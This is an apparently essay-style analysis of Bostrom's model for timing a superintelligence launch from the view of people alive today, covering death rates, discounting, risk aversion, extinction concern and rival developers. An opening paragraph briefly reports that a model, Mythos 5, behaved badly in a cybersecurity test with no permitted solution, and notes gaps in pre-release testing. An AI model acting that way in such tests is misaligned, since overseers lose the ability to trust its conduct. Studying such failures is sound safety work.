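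The launch risk also depends on what a model can do when it misbehaves. If a new model is willing to cause harm 30% of the time instead of 80%, but is 2.7 times as likely to succeed when it tries, the danger is about the same. The P(t) in the timing models refers to superintelligence, which would be more capable than any system Anthropic tested. Safety work has to reduce models' willingness to do harm faster than advances in capability increase the danger, and the failure rates measure only that willingness.

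Nothing in Anthropic's pre-release tests suggested that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has now added one, and expects that other gaps in its tests remain. A developer in that position can count the failures it has fixed, but to estimate g it would also need to know how much of the risk comes from failures it hasn't yet thought to test for.

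## Whose death rate belongs in the model

Bostrom's paper cites 170,000 ordinary deaths a day. That comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of a world population of 8.2 billion. His timing model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year.

The gap comes from assuming a constant hazard. An average of 40 remaining years implies an annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, only if people die at the same rate at every age. A real group can have 40 years left on average and still lose few of its members in the next decade. At a constant 2.5% a year, 22% of people die within ten years, compared with about 9% under a realistic pattern of deaths.

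### A threshold for any death rate

The model is easy to repair. Let μ(t) be the yearly death rate, t years from now, among the people alive today who are still living by then. Balancing the gains and losses from one more year of waiting, as before, gives

P(t) = (μ(t) - m1)/(μ(t) + r).

The only change is that μ(t) replaces the constant m0, so the threshold now changes with the death rate. The average number of years people have left doesn't appear in the threshold. A successful launch gives every survivor the same 1,400 years, so the harm from a short delay depends only on how many people die during it.

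With the usual 10% safety progress, a death rate of 0.76% lowers the threshold from 19% to 6%. If the launch risk is 50% today and the death rate stays at 0.76%, the best wait is 20 years instead of nine.

The death rate of people alive today will rise as they get older. Suppose it starts at 0.76% and grows by a fixed percentage each year. To match Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years of life, it has to grow by about 3.7% a year, which takes it to 1.3% after 15 years. The best launch date is then 15 years away, with a launch risk of about 10%.

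An exact answer would need the death rate at every age and the number of people of each age, but leaving out this detail doesn't change the result much. GeoRank, a statistics website that uses UN life tables, lists the remaining life expectancy of a 30-year-old as 48 years. If that were the average for everyone alive, the best wait would be 16 years.

The next table compares the two versions of the model at 10% safety progress. The right-hand columns are illustrative calculations and do not come from Bostrom.

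| Launch risk today | Best wait, constant 2.5% | Launch risk then | Best wait, realistic death rate | Launch risk then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 5% | none | 5% |
| 20% | 0.7 years | 19% | 8 years | 8% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 19% | 15 years | 11% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 19% | 18 years | 12% |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 19% | 19 years | 12% |

The correction matters most when today's risk is fairly low. Someone who puts the risk at 15% should want to launch immediately if the death rate is constant, but should wait about six years if it is realistic.

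Bostrom's broader conclusion holds, since the best waits are still years or decades rather than centuries. But the risk that people alive today should accept at launch falls by roughly half, without any change in ethics or in beliefs about AI.

### Best dates by age

The same condition applies to one person if μ is that person's own death rate. At 10% safety progress, the acceptable launch risk is about 3% for someone whose yearly chance of dying is 0.4%, and about 36% for someone whose chance is 6%. In rich countries, those are roughly the death rates at ages 50 and just over 80.

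Delaying a launch currently adds almost nothing to a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death, because their death rate is already about 0.07% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes for everyone after a successful launch.

They shouldn't wait forever, because their death rate will rise as they age. The table assumes an annual death rate of 0.07% up to age 30 that doubles every eight years afterwards, which roughly matches the pattern in rich countries. The risk of launching today is again 50%, falling by 10% a year.

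| Age today | Yearly death rate | Acceptable risk today | Best wait | Launch risk then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | about 0% | 28 years | 3% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 1% | 19 years | 7% |
| 50 | 0.4% | 3% | 14 years | 11% |
| 60 | 0.9% | 8% | 10 years | 17% |
| 70 | 2.2% | 17% | 6 years | 26% |
| 80 | 5.3% | 33% | 2.5 years | 38% |
| 90 | 13% | 54% | none | 50% |

A death rate of 2.5% is typical of someone aged about 71. Bostrom's average person therefore has the current death rate of a 71-year-old but the life expectancy of someone much younger. The best wait for this person is 9.4 years, which is close to the best wait for a 60-year-old in this report.

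Older people have much more to lose from a badly timed launch. If the launch came in 15 years, a 20-year-old could expect 1,257 years of life, 6% less than at the launch date best for them. An 80-year-old could expect about 250 years instead of 745, because they would probably die before the launch.

These dates assume that death rates at each age stay at today's levels, as standard life tables do. The CDC, the US public-health agency, calls such a table a "snapshot" of current mortality. A 20-year-old will probably benefit from decades of ordinary medical progress, which would make their best wait even longer.

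Age also affects whether a delay would ever end. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines that the people who control the launch are always young and healthy enough not to hurry. By the date they chose, similar people have replaced them and have their own reasons to wait. The numbers above fit this scenario. After 28 years, the launch risk would have fallen to about 3%, but people who were 20 by then would want to wait another 16 years. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent endless postponement in most cases. He worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over the date.

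### If death rates change before the launch

Bostrom also considers what happens if background mortality changes once a system is ready to launch. In this model, he assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, discounts later years by 3% a year, and includes some risk aversion over lifespan. Safety work removes risk at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years, and 2% after that.

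The table gives his best waits in years when a system is ready today.

| Background mortality | Launch risk 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2.5% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Doubles to 5% | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 5.0 |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.3 | 6.3 | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| Falls to 0.07%, with discounting of 1.5% | 5.1 | 14.9 | 33.8 | 41.2 |

The figures 1.3 and 6.3 recur because safety progress slows sharply at those points. Someone with good reason to wait through a period of faster progress often has no reason to wait past its end, even if their death rate is somewhat higher or lower than expected.

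Bostrom says the fall in mortality lengthens the waits, "but not dramatically so". One reason is that the safety gains come early. The other is the discount rate, which the formula adds to the death rate because both make a later launch less valuable. The two rates total 5.5% a year at first, and cutting mortality by 97% lowers the total only to about 3.1%. The last row of the table shows how much longer the waits become with a lower discount rate.

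If people did not discount the future and already died at only 0.07% a year, a launch could not lengthen their lives, so no risk would be worth taking for the sake of longevity. A better quality of life could still justify a launch eventually. If a launch doubled the value of each year, the threshold for launching in the simpler timing model would be a risk of about 0.3%. A risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year takes 47 years to get that low. Bostrom similarly argues that people might still want to launch even if nobody died, provided that life would be much better afterwards, that they discounted the future and that safety kept improving.

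He thinks mortality is more likely to rise suddenly than to fall suddenly. AI systems just short of superintelligence could spread the ability to make biological weapons, run swarms of autonomous drones, or raise international tensions enough to start a major war. They could also speed up medicine, but new treatments would still take time to go through clinical trials and reach billions of people. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist.

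The argument is plausible for the first few years. A wait of 15 or 20 years would allow time for trials and distribution, so it matters less that medical progress is slow.

### Life extension without superintelligence

If medicine could stop ageing without superintelligence, much of the case for haste would disappear. Bostrom accepts this and adds that it would be enough for people to foresee the breakthrough. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they might prefer to launch in 50 years, since most of them could expect to be alive then. Their risk of dying during that wait would be like the risk of waiting less than ten years now, because they would spend five years at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it.

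In the timing model, with a launch risk of 20% today, progress of 10% a year and Bostrom's constant 2.5% mortality, the best wait is eight months. If everyone knew that mortality would fall by 90% in five years, the best wait would rise to about 24 years.

DaystarEld, a commenter on Bostrom's forum post, objected that he never estimates how likely a life-extension breakthrough is without superintelligence. The paper covers eight scenarios for safety progress and three discount rates, but it includes life extension by other means only as a variation. DaystarEld wanted probabilities for the next 20, 30 and 40 years. Without them, the commenter argued, the paper represents the position of a person over 60 with cancer and no family, rather than that of existing people in general.

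The jibe is partly unfair, because Bostrom discusses how the best launch date differs for old and young people, but it is quite accurate about his death rate. The objection to the missing probabilities is also sound, since his main tables in effect set the chance of a breakthrough before launch to zero.

How much the omission matters depends on when the breakthrough would come. Suppose the launch risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, and a treatment will certainly cut everyone's death rate by 90%. With mortality at a constant 2.5%, waiting for the treatment beats launching in nine years only if it arrives within about 16 years, but with the realistic death rate the limit is about 20 years. Waiting then means launching about 32 years from now, at a risk below 2%. A breakthrough 30 or 40 years away would come too late to change the best launch date for today's population as a whole,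 though it could still matter a lot to the young.

The general trend shows little sign of anything so fast. *New UN report shows prospects for global life expectancy* (Magobe, 2024) reports that global life expectancy is 73.3 years, up 8.4 years since 1995, and that the UN projects 77.4 years for 2054. The projected gain is about seven weeks a year. To keep pace with ageing, life expectancy would have to rise by a full year each year, which enthusiasts call longevity escape velocity.

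That is weak evidence about a breakthrough, because population projections mostly extend existing trends, and a treatment that slowed ageing itself would break those trends. Neither Bostrom nor DaystarEld offered a probability, and Bostrom apologised that his reply contained "nothing numerical".

In that reply, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best wait. He said technical progress had been slow, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to affect global mortality. He hoped that AI short of full superintelligence could speed up the work, and saw this as a reason to put off any pause until AI was advanced enough to be most useful to medicine.

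The reply doesn't cover what to do if nobody knows whether a treatment is coming. In the worked case, the best launch date is about 15 years away anyway, so people don't need to settle the question now. By then they would know whether any treatment had slowed ageing in large trials, and could wait longer if one had. The uncertainty matters more for someone whose estimate of the launch risk is low enough to favour launching today, because a launch can't be undone if a cure turns out to have been close.

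Other readers of the post proposed cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. One said that Bostrom's reasoning becomes a good argument for cryonics if you replace the chance of doom with the chance that cryonics doesn't work. Like launching superintelligence, cryonics is a gamble that offers a very long life, but it doesn't put anyone else at risk.

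Preserving people after death would also make delay less harmful, since someone who died during the wait might still benefit from a later launch. If half of those who died could be revived after a successful launch, the best wait in Bostrom's standard example would rise from nine years to about 17. Bostrom thinks there is a "somewhat decent chance" that existing methods preserve people well enough. But hardly anyone signs up, and he considers the social obstacles formidable.

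He also pointed out that longer lives wouldn't remove every danger of waiting. A nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a general breakdown of order could kill most existing people even if humanity later recovered. If people somehow became safe individually and collectively, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious approach to AI.

### Priority for the worse off

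So far each person's expected years have counted equally. Many theories of social policy are prioritarian, meaning they give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this usually favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor, ill or miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Those who are old or seriously ill may also die before a launch becomes safer.

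His argument is much stronger for age and illness than for poverty. In the timing model without discounting, present hardship hardly affects the acceptable risk, because the years before a launch are so few compared with the 1,400 expected after it. For the 50-year-old in the table, the acceptable risk is 3.0% if a launch would leave quality of life unchanged and 3.3% if quality of life would double. The acceptable risk would never exceed 3.6%, however much better life became.

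Poverty matters more if it shortens lives. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones, although their younger populations narrow the gap. But the timing condition depends on how many people die in the next few years, and a country with a short life expectancy can still have a low death rate if most of its people are young. His comparison of remaining years therefore doesn't show which countries have more reason to hurry.

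Giving priority to the worse off can also favour delay, if the young count as worse off. For one 20-year-old and one 80-year-old from the table above, the best launch date is six and a half years away if their expected years count equally. Counting the older person's years double brings it forward to about four and a half years away, and counting the younger person's years double pushes it back to ten.

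Bostrom considers several ways to decide between the old and the young. If people are worse off when they have fewer years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner. If people are worse off when they have lived fewer years, the young get priority and the launch should come later.

He rejects the second measure with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic condition that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a treatment that would let either live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He thinks it more plausible to compare the total length of their lives without the treatment, which is 30 years for both.

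On that measure, the young in rich countries tend to be better off than the old, since they can expect decades of medical progress. Bostrom thinks total lifespan there may be shortest for people now around 80, because people much older than that have already outlived most others. Giving priority to the worse off would again favour an early launch. In poor countries the pattern is less clear, because so many deaths occur in infancy.

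A foreseeable cure for ageing would strengthen this effect. People who would die just before the cure arrived would have far shorter lives than those who lived to receive it, so a prioritarian would give their interests extra weight. They would therefore have a stronger claim to an early launch, even though the cure would give most people a reason to wait.

The main challenge to this is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 makes a person hardly any better off. A related view in medical ethics, "fair innings", holds that everyone deserves a chance at a normal lifespan. If it became normal to live to 500, the fair share would presumably rise too, but the threshold in the full cup view would stay at about 70.

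The full-cup view would make the best wait much longer. At the death rates used above, a 20-year-old can expect to live 47.3 of the 50 years before turning 70. A successful launch today would raise that to 49.1. If no later year counted and life became no better, a launch today would justify a risk of less than 4%, even if the only alternative were never to launch. The corresponding figure in Bostrom's launch-or-never model was 97%.

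If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit for the 20-year-old would rise to 52%. The case for taking a large risk would then depend almost entirely on how much better life became. Older people who had already lived full lives would have little to lose from a failed launch, so the interests of the young would count for more in choosing the date.

Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the conditions that usually come with it, such as illness, pain and loneliness. Extra years of that kind may have little appeal, but a successful launch would restore people's health and let their friends and families live on too. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people who might have to make decisions for them underestimated how much the patients valued their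 remaining time. A year later, the surviving patients were even less willing to give up time.

The study is good evidence against the strict view that life after 70 has no value. But its question was about one more year of life, and the choice about superintelligence involves more than a thousand. Someone could value their eighty-first year highly and still doubt that 1,400 years are worth 35 times as much as 40.

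## What a longer life is worth, and whether only existing lives count

A person might not value 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40, either because they care less about distant years just because they are distant, or because they value each added year less than the one before. Bostrom's fuller models allow for both, and for the possibility that a successful launch makes life better as well as longer. Some of his critics share Haggstrom's complaint that people want humanity to go on after them, and that no weighting of their own years can capture this.

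### Discounting and better lives

The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which later life-years lose weight purely because they are later. It doesn't include the chance of dying first, which the hazards already cover. At 3% a year, Bostrom's medium value, a year of life 23 years away counts for half as much as one now, and a year of life a century away counts for a twentieth as much.

The formula adds the discount rate ρ to the death rate, so a life expectancy of 40 years falls from 1/m0 to 1/(m0 + ρ), or about 18 discounted years. A life expectancy of 1,400 years falls from 1/m1 to 1/(m1 + ρ), or about 33. The long life is then worth 1.8 times as much as the ordinary one instead of 35 times, and 95% of the long life's value comes from its first 98 years.

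A year multiplied by its quality weight, q0 before the launch or q1 after it, is a quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY. Living on without a launch is worth A = q0/(m0 + ρ) discounted QALYs. A successful launch is worth C = q1/(m1 + ρ) to someone who is alive to see it. The expected value of a launch t years from now is therefore

E(t) = A(1 - e^(-(m0 + ρ)t)) + C e^(-(m0 + ρ)t) (1 - P(t)).

Differentiating gives

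E'(t) = e^(-(m0 + ρ)t) × [q0 + rP(t)C - (m0 + ρ)(1 - P(t))C].

As in the simpler model, the bracket compares the year lived while waiting and the gain from a safer launch with the loss from delay. That loss now has two causes, because the person may die before the launch (m0) and would rather have its benefits sooner (ρ). The bracket is zero when the launch risk equals

p* = [(m0 + ρ) - (q0/q1)(m1 + ρ)] / (m0 + ρ + r).

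If life after the launch is no better than life now, ρ cancels out of the numerator and the threshold becomes (m0 - m1)/(m0 + ρ + r). Discounting then always lowers the threshold, because a launch risks the next few decades, which keep most of their weight, to gain centuries that lose nearly all of theirs. With a launch risk of 50% today and safety progress of 10% a year, a discount rate of 3% lowers the threshold from 18.6% to 15.1% and lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3.

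The effect is much larger when safety work achieves little. With no progress, the highest risk worth taking falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom writes that discounting rarely produces very long delays unless the rate is quite high. But in 12 of the 49 cases in his grid for the medium rate, the best choice is to wait at least 29 years or never launch. All 12 combine a launch risk of at least 50% with progress of 1% a year or less.

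Some of these waits are absurd if taken literally. For a risk of 95% and progress of 0.1% a year, the grid gives a wait of 784 years. At a constant mortality of 2.5%, only about 25 of the eight billion people alive today would live to see that launch, so in a model that counts only existing people, waiting that long is effectively the same as never launching.

Readers who check the algebra will find a misprint in Bostrom's appendix on discounting. His threshold equation has

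p0(m0 + ρ + r) = (m0 - m1)e^(-rt),

but the exponent should be positive. Solving the equation as printed would put the best launch date in the past whenever waiting is worthwhile. His final formula for the launch date has the right sign and agrees with his tables.

### When impatience favours an earlier launch

Discounting can have the opposite effect if a launch would also make life better, because the improvement would begin soon after the launch and an impatient person dislikes waiting for it. The table gives the best wait in years, calculated from the formula, for a launch risk of 50% today and progress of 10% a year.

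| Discount rate | Life no better | Twice as good | Ten times as good | Better without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.4 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 1.5% | 10.4 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 3% | 11.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Reading down the first column, a higher discount rate delays the launch, and in the other columns it brings the launch forward. The direction changes when q1/q0 passes

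1 + (m0 - m1)/r,

which doesn't depend on the discount rate. At 10% safety progress, discounting hastens the launch if life afterwards would be more than 23% better. At 1% progress, life would have to be 3.4 times as good. When safety hardly improves, the choice is close to launching now or never, and discounting then counts against a launch because it shrinks a long life more than a short one.

Bostrom attributes the reversal to the size of the improvement in quality, but his tables show that the rate of safety progress matters too. When life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% shortens the best wait from 6.7 years to 5.7 with a 50% risk and 10% progress, but lengthens it from 27 years to 31 with an 80% risk and 1% progress.

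A better life after the launch raises the threshold only up to a point. As q1 grows without limit, the threshold approaches

(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r).

At a 3% discount rate and 10% progress, this limit is 34%. The threshold is 25% if life would be twice as good and 32% if it would be ten times as good. As with longer lives, a better life after launch raises the loss from a failed launch and the loss from delay in the same proportion. So even someone who expected paradise would wait 3.6 years if the risk today were 50%.

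All of this assumes that people discount at a constant rate. In a footnote, Bostrom describes a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only at around 50% a minute, which is absurd in any other context. People often discount the immediate future far more steeply than the distant future. Someone who discounts this way could approve of a launch in ten years, decide "not today" when the day came, and postpone it again on every later date.

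### Risk aversion over lifespan

Bostrom uses a standard formula from economics to represent people's reluctance to stake their lives on a coin flip for twice as many years:

u(x) = x^(1-γ)/(1-γ).

Here x is a person's total discounted QALYs, and γ measures how quickly extra QALYs lose value. If γ is zero, each extra QALY is worth the same. The person chooses the launch date that maximizes the expected value of u across failed and successful launches.

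Bostrom's main value for γ is 0.26. It comes from health economics studies that fit curves to how people value longer and shorter lives. According to Bostrom, the value of a life of T years in these studies is typically proportional to T raised to a power between 0.65 and 0.85. Since γ is 1 minus the power, γ ranges from 0.15 to 0.35, and 0.26 corresponds to a power of 0.74. He cites one study that fitted both power and exponential curves, and another in which the power curve predicted people's answers best overall.

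The next table uses a discount rate of 3%, a life after launch that is twice as good, a 50% launch risk today and 10% progress. Bostrom gives the waits for values of γ up to 0.35, and the rest follows from his formulas. The second column is the highest risk of immediate death that a person would accept for a chance to double their remaining discounted QALYs.

| γ | Risk accepted to double remaining life | Best wait | Launch risk then |
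|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 7.7 years | 22% |
| 0.26 | 40% | 8.4 years | 21% |
| 0.35 | 36% | 9.0 years | 19% |
| 1 | none | 13 years | 13% |

A γ of 0.26 is therefore a very weak form of the caution it is meant to represent. Bostrom thinks people might refuse the coin flip even with a bonus year of life added. A person with this γ would accept it if heads multiplied their remaining years by 2.6, and would accept a 40% risk of dying immediately for a chance to double them.

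Even so, he seems right that risk aversion doesn't radically change the results. The person in the last row would refuse any gamble with a chance of immediate death, however small, but would still launch in 13 years. By then, they would have had 13 more years of life even if the launch failed.

Bostrom may also be counting the same preference twice, because he applies γ to years he has already discounted. People may value 40 more years at less than twice the value of 20 because they discount the later years. Discounting at 3% makes 40 years worth 1.55 times as much as 20, while a γ of 0.26 makes them worth 1.67 times as much, so discounting alone could explain all of the curvature in that comparison. If the studies' estimates of γ include this discounting, the true effect of risk aversion is smaller than in the table.

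Another flaw of the power formula is that it always favors a short wait over an immediate launch, even when safety work achieves nothing and waiting should be pointless for anyone willing to launch at all. A failed launch today leaves no remaining life, and the formula's curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the first moments of waiting add value at an unlimited rate.

At a low launch risk, the effect is very small. With no safety progress, the best wait is about one second at a 1% risk, 11 minutes at 5%, and three days at 20%. At 50% it is 1.7 years, which gives about 1.7% more expected utility than launching at once. However, Bostrom's table lists "launch asap" for that case. The next row, where progress is 0.1% a year, lists a wait of 1.9 years. Nearly all of that wait comes from the shape of the curve, because even with no progress, waiting 1.9 years is about 1.7% better than launching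 at once.

Bostrom's alternative, an exponential curve, has a finite slope at zero. With that curve, it is best to launch immediately in both cases, and the best wait in the main example falls from 8.4 years to 7.4. Counting the years a person has already lived also fixes the problem, because a failed launch then never leaves them with a total of zero. For someone who counts 30 past years, the best wait in the main example is about 7.5 years. The flaw therefore makes little difference to the main example, but it invalidates some of the short waits calculated for slow progress.

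### Do people want only longer lives for themselves?

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in a reply to Bostrom's forum post that a sum of QALYs leaves out some things ordinary people want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, was harsher. He compared the paper's perspective to that of someone who doesn't want to die and is indifferent to killing others to avoid it, and called that attitude "deeply sociopathic". He asked readers to imagine everyone becoming infertile but living happily until they died. He was confident that practically any elected politician would call this a catastrophe. Yet the end of humanity in this scenario would not reduce the sum of existing people's QALYs.

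Habryka also argued that the same reasoning would have led every earlier generation to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. This goes too far if success means a lifespan of 1,400 years. In the launch-or-never model, a person with 40 years left should then gamble only if the chance of success is at least 3%, and discounting future years at 3% raises that threshold to 56%. But if success meant living for a million years and people didn't discount, a chance of one in 25,000 would be enough. The objection is therefore strong against a model that counts every year equally and puts no limit on lifespan.

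Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different moral theories share power. He argued that if ethics is complicated, it helps to study one element at a time. He repeated that concern for ageing parents conflicts with concern for children. He said the wish that the world should not end belongs in the impersonal analysis he had set aside. As for understanding the world, he said that most people already don't understand how most technology works, and that AI might explain it to them.

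He also pointed out that real governments take an even narrower view. Voters care relatively little about people in other countries, and states spend far more on amenities for their current citizens than on nuclear waste or the climate. Habryka replied that governments plan decades ahead on climate and centuries ahead on nuclear waste. He thinks they neglect the distant future mainly because they can't predict it, and that this doesn't excuse neglecting extinction, because a country whose people are all dead has no future to predict.

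Studying one element at a time is a fair defence, but the paper makes two separate restrictions. It counts only people who already exist, and it measures their interests only in QALYs. Counting only existing people is a respectable position in ethics. Another commenter objected to the word "sociopathic" because many committed altruists sincerely hold person-affecting views and doubt that creating new happy people is altruistic while existing people suffer.

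The second restriction is the one that excludes humanity's survival. As the same commenter noted, a person-affecting view could count people's goals as well as their welfare. On such a view, extinction would harm any existing person who strongly wants humanity to survive, and that harm would belong in the sum. Bostrom was therefore wrong to leave this wish entirely to the impersonal analysis, and Kulveit's objection holds even if future people don't count.

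Counting people's wishes would also mean counting the wishes of those who don't want what a launch offers. One reader of Bostrom's post observed that many people, religious or not, see the pursuit of immortality as hubris. Some of them might find a society transformed by superintelligence almost as unwelcome as the end of humanity, yet the model assigns them the same 1,400 good years as everyone else.

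### How much people care about extinction

How far these wishes would move the launch date depends on how strong they are. A reader who sided with Bostrom argued that they are weak compared with people's concern for themselves and their living families. As evidence, the reader cited falling birth rates across the world, political debate that is nearly always about people alive today, and emissions that keep rising because people want cheap energy. The reader accepted that most people have some concern for humanity's future, but argued that it would have to be very strong to outweigh their interest in avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive.

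This evidence from behaviour is weaker than it looks. A couple can decide against a third child and still be horrified at the thought of no more children being born anywhere. No one person's family size or savings noticeably affects whether humanity survives, so we can learn little from such choices about how much people value its survival. Rising emissions partly reflect the same problem, since each person who cuts back bears the full burden of doing so and gets almost none of the benefit.

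The reader's best evidence was a survey reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, 2019). It asked people in Britain and the United States to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then judged which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. The study counted those who said the second difference was greater as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

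Only about a quarter did so when the researchers put the question plainly. The share rose to about half when they asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to about three quarters when they told people that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future far better than today. Most people also agreed that humanity should try to prevent its own extinction.

The plain version supports the reader's claim that most people don't think first of the loss of future generations. But the version with a wonderful future is closer to the choice in the timing models, which assume that a successful launch brings such a future. Answers also shifted a lot between the versions, which suggests that many people have no settled opinion, so we shouldn't assume that either share reflects what they would want after thinking it over.

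### Adding a loss for extinction

The timing model can include a wish for humanity to survive. Suppose that extinction is as bad for a person as losing D years of their own life, on top of the years they lose by dying in it. They care about this even if they die before the launch. Subtracting D × P(t) from the expected life-years in the undiscounted model and differentiating gives a new condition for the best date:

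P(t) = (m0 - m1) / (m0 + r + r m1 D e^(m0 t)).

Without D, this is the original threshold. Adding D lowers the starting threshold and makes it keep falling over time, because the person becomes less likely to live to benefit from a launch but would mind extinction just as much. The table gives the results for a launch risk of 50% today and progress of 10% a year.

| Extra loss from extinction, in years of one's own life | Best wait | Launch risk then |
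|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 40 | 9.6 years | 18% |
| 840 | 14 years | 11% |
| 1,400 | 17 years | 8% |
| 14,000 | 39 years | 0.8% |

The longest wait would be somewhat shorter if the model included the chance that humanity dies out from another cause first.

The second row describes someone who would give up all 40 of their remaining years to save humanity. That is heroic by ordinary standards, yet they would delay the launch by only about three months, because 40 years is little compared with a possible 1,400. If the person discounts everything at 3%, including the loss from extinction, their remaining life is worth 18 discounted years and the long life only 33. The same willingness to die for humanity then delays the launch by five years, from 11.3 years away to 16.4. In the model, how much concern for humanity delays the launch therefore depends heavily on whether distant years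 of one's own life count in full.

If someone cares as much about humanity's survival as about their own 1,400 years of life, extinction counts as an extra loss of 1,400 years. In the launch-or-never model, this lowers the highest risk they would accept from 97% to 49%.

The survey doesn't rule out a loss of nearly this size, even among people who didn't find extinction uniquely bad. The first catastrophe in the question kills 80% of humanity, and going from there to extinction kills only another 20%. For the second step to be worse than the first, the end of humanity would have to add a loss, beyond the deaths themselves, equal to more than 60% of everyone's lives. Someone could put that loss just below 60% and still care a great deal about humanity ending. If they kept the same proportion when people stood to live for 1,400 years, the extra loss would be just under 840 years, and they would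 want to wait about 14 years instead of nine.

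## What the models can and cannot tell policymakers

A government that accepted one of these launch dates would have to keep to it for years, and whoever held office on that date could redo the calculation. If each new calculation gave a later date, the launch would never happen. The dates are also calculated as if a single planner controlled the launch, but several rival companies are now developing the most capable AI systems.

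### Does the date hold when it arrives?

The forum reader suspected that rerunning the model each year would produce another three-year wait. The model counts only people who are alive, and the living population in every later year will have about 40 years left on average, so the reader expected each run to start with the same conditions.

The basic model doesn't have this problem because the risk keeps falling towards a fixed threshold. With a launch risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year, a wait of 9.4 years today becomes 8.4 years next year. Discounting at a constant rate doesn't change this.

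Risk aversion over lifespan leads people to postpone a launch they had planned if they recalculate using only the years still ahead. Someone with Bostrom's γ of 0.26, who discounts at 3% and expects life to be twice as good after a launch, plans to wait 8.4 years. At that point the launch risk is 21%, but recalculating makes it best to wait another 15 months. The next two recalculations add about six months and then about four. The wait never quite reaches zero, because the power curve used to value years of life is infinitely steep at zero years.

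How much this matters depends on how often people reconsider the decision. A committee that reviewed it once a year would launch after about ten years. One that reviewed it every day would wait about 15 years, until the risk was near 10% and the best further delay was only a day. Someone who kept counting the years lived since the original plan would postpone the original launch date by only a few weeks.

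The reader's own reason is stronger when death rates vary by age. Under the realistic death rates used earlier, today's population should launch in 15 years at a risk of 11%, partly because its members will by then be older and dying faster. If a government reran the calculation in year 15 for everyone then alive, it would include people born in the meantime. If the death rate across the whole population were still 0.76%, the risk threshold for launching would be 6%, and the launch would be delayed to year 20. It would not be delayed again, because the threshold would stay at 6% and the risk would have fallen to that level.

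If the risk doesn't fall as expected, the models can justify either endless delay or an immediate launch, depending on how officials interpret the bad news. Suppose officials expect safety work to remove 10% of the risk each year, but a year later the risk that launch would kill everyone is still 50%. If they blame bad luck and keep their forecast, the formula gives a wait of 9.4 years again, and will do so every time this happens. If they cut their forecast to below about 2.3% a year, launching immediately becomes the best choice, even at 50% risk.

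The useful output of these models is a rule about acceptable risk, and the launch date is only a forecast of when that rule will be satisfied. On the person-affecting view, the rule is to launch once another year of safety work would no longer reduce the risk enough to make up for that year's deaths. A government could adopt this rule without naming a year, and the launch date would shift if research went faster or slower than expected. Even a fixed figure such as 19% is correct for only one death rate and one rate of progress. Bostrom reaches a similar position when he adds safety tests to his model and solves for a policy that responds to their results. He points out that such tests are worth little unless decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

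### When more than one developer can launch

Suppose two developers could each launch today. Both care only about expected life-years and both expect safety work to remove 10% of the risk a year, but one puts today's risk at 20% and the other at 80%. The first would wait eight months and the second nearly 14 years. Since either can launch alone, the first launch would happen in eight months.

If the true figure is 50%, halfway between their estimates, that launch carries a 47% risk and gives people 736 expected years of life instead of 910. Neither developer is reckless by the model's standards. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse, and it gets worse with more developers because the launch date depends on the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten honest guesses will usually be further from the truth than the lowest of two.

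The cautious developer's own reasoning also changes, because a risk threshold applies only to those who can stop everyone else from launching. It estimates that the rival's launch will carry a 75% risk and leave people with 351 expected years. Waiting 14 years would give them 818, but that is no longer possible. If the cautious developer thinks its own precautions would cut the risk of launching today to 70%, going first gives people 420 expected years. It should then launch at once, at nearly four times the risk it would accept if it were alone.

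The two developers still have a lot of room for a deal. If both waited five years, people would lose only 27 of 1,121 expected years by the confident developer's estimate, and would have 657 years instead of 420 by the cautious developer's. The confident developer's estimated loss is small because life expectancy hardly changes near the best launch date. The deal requires that each side can check that the other is waiting.

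### Three kinds of pause

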